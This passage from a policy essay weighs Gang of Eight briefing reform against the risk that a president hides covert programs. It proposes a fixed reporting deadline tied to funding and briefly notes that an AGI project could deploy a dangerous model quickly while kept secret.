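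Block replies that leaks and whistleblowers make it very hard to hide a program forever. That is probably true, but the warrantless surveillance program stayed secret for about four years, partly because The New York Times held its story for 13 months. An AGI project could finish a dangerous model and start using it in much less time than that.

The earlier invented example gives a rough idea of how much extra secrecy would cancel the benefits of reform. A lone member who could easily get a second opinion objected to 12 of the 20 unlawful programs, and one with staff and counsel would object to 18. If stricter rules provided that help but led the president to hide a third of the unlawful programs, the number would fall back to 12. In the harsher version, where the lone member never objects, reform is better unless the president hides every unlawful program. But presidents would probably hide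 the most doubtful programs first, so hiding even a few could do a lot of damage.

The best approach is to make briefing the eight easier for the president than telling no one in Congress. Current law already does this to some extent, because a president who tells none of the eight must later inform both intelligence committees fully. But the law only requires this "in a timely fashion". Congress could replace those words with a fixed number of days, and end the operation's funding if the president missed the deadline.

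A reform should also keep the small first briefing. A president planning a dangerous raid could still tell eight people, explain the risk and have 30 days before the audience grew. Abolishing the Gang of Eight would take away that option, and some presidents would probably respond by telling nobody until the operation was over.
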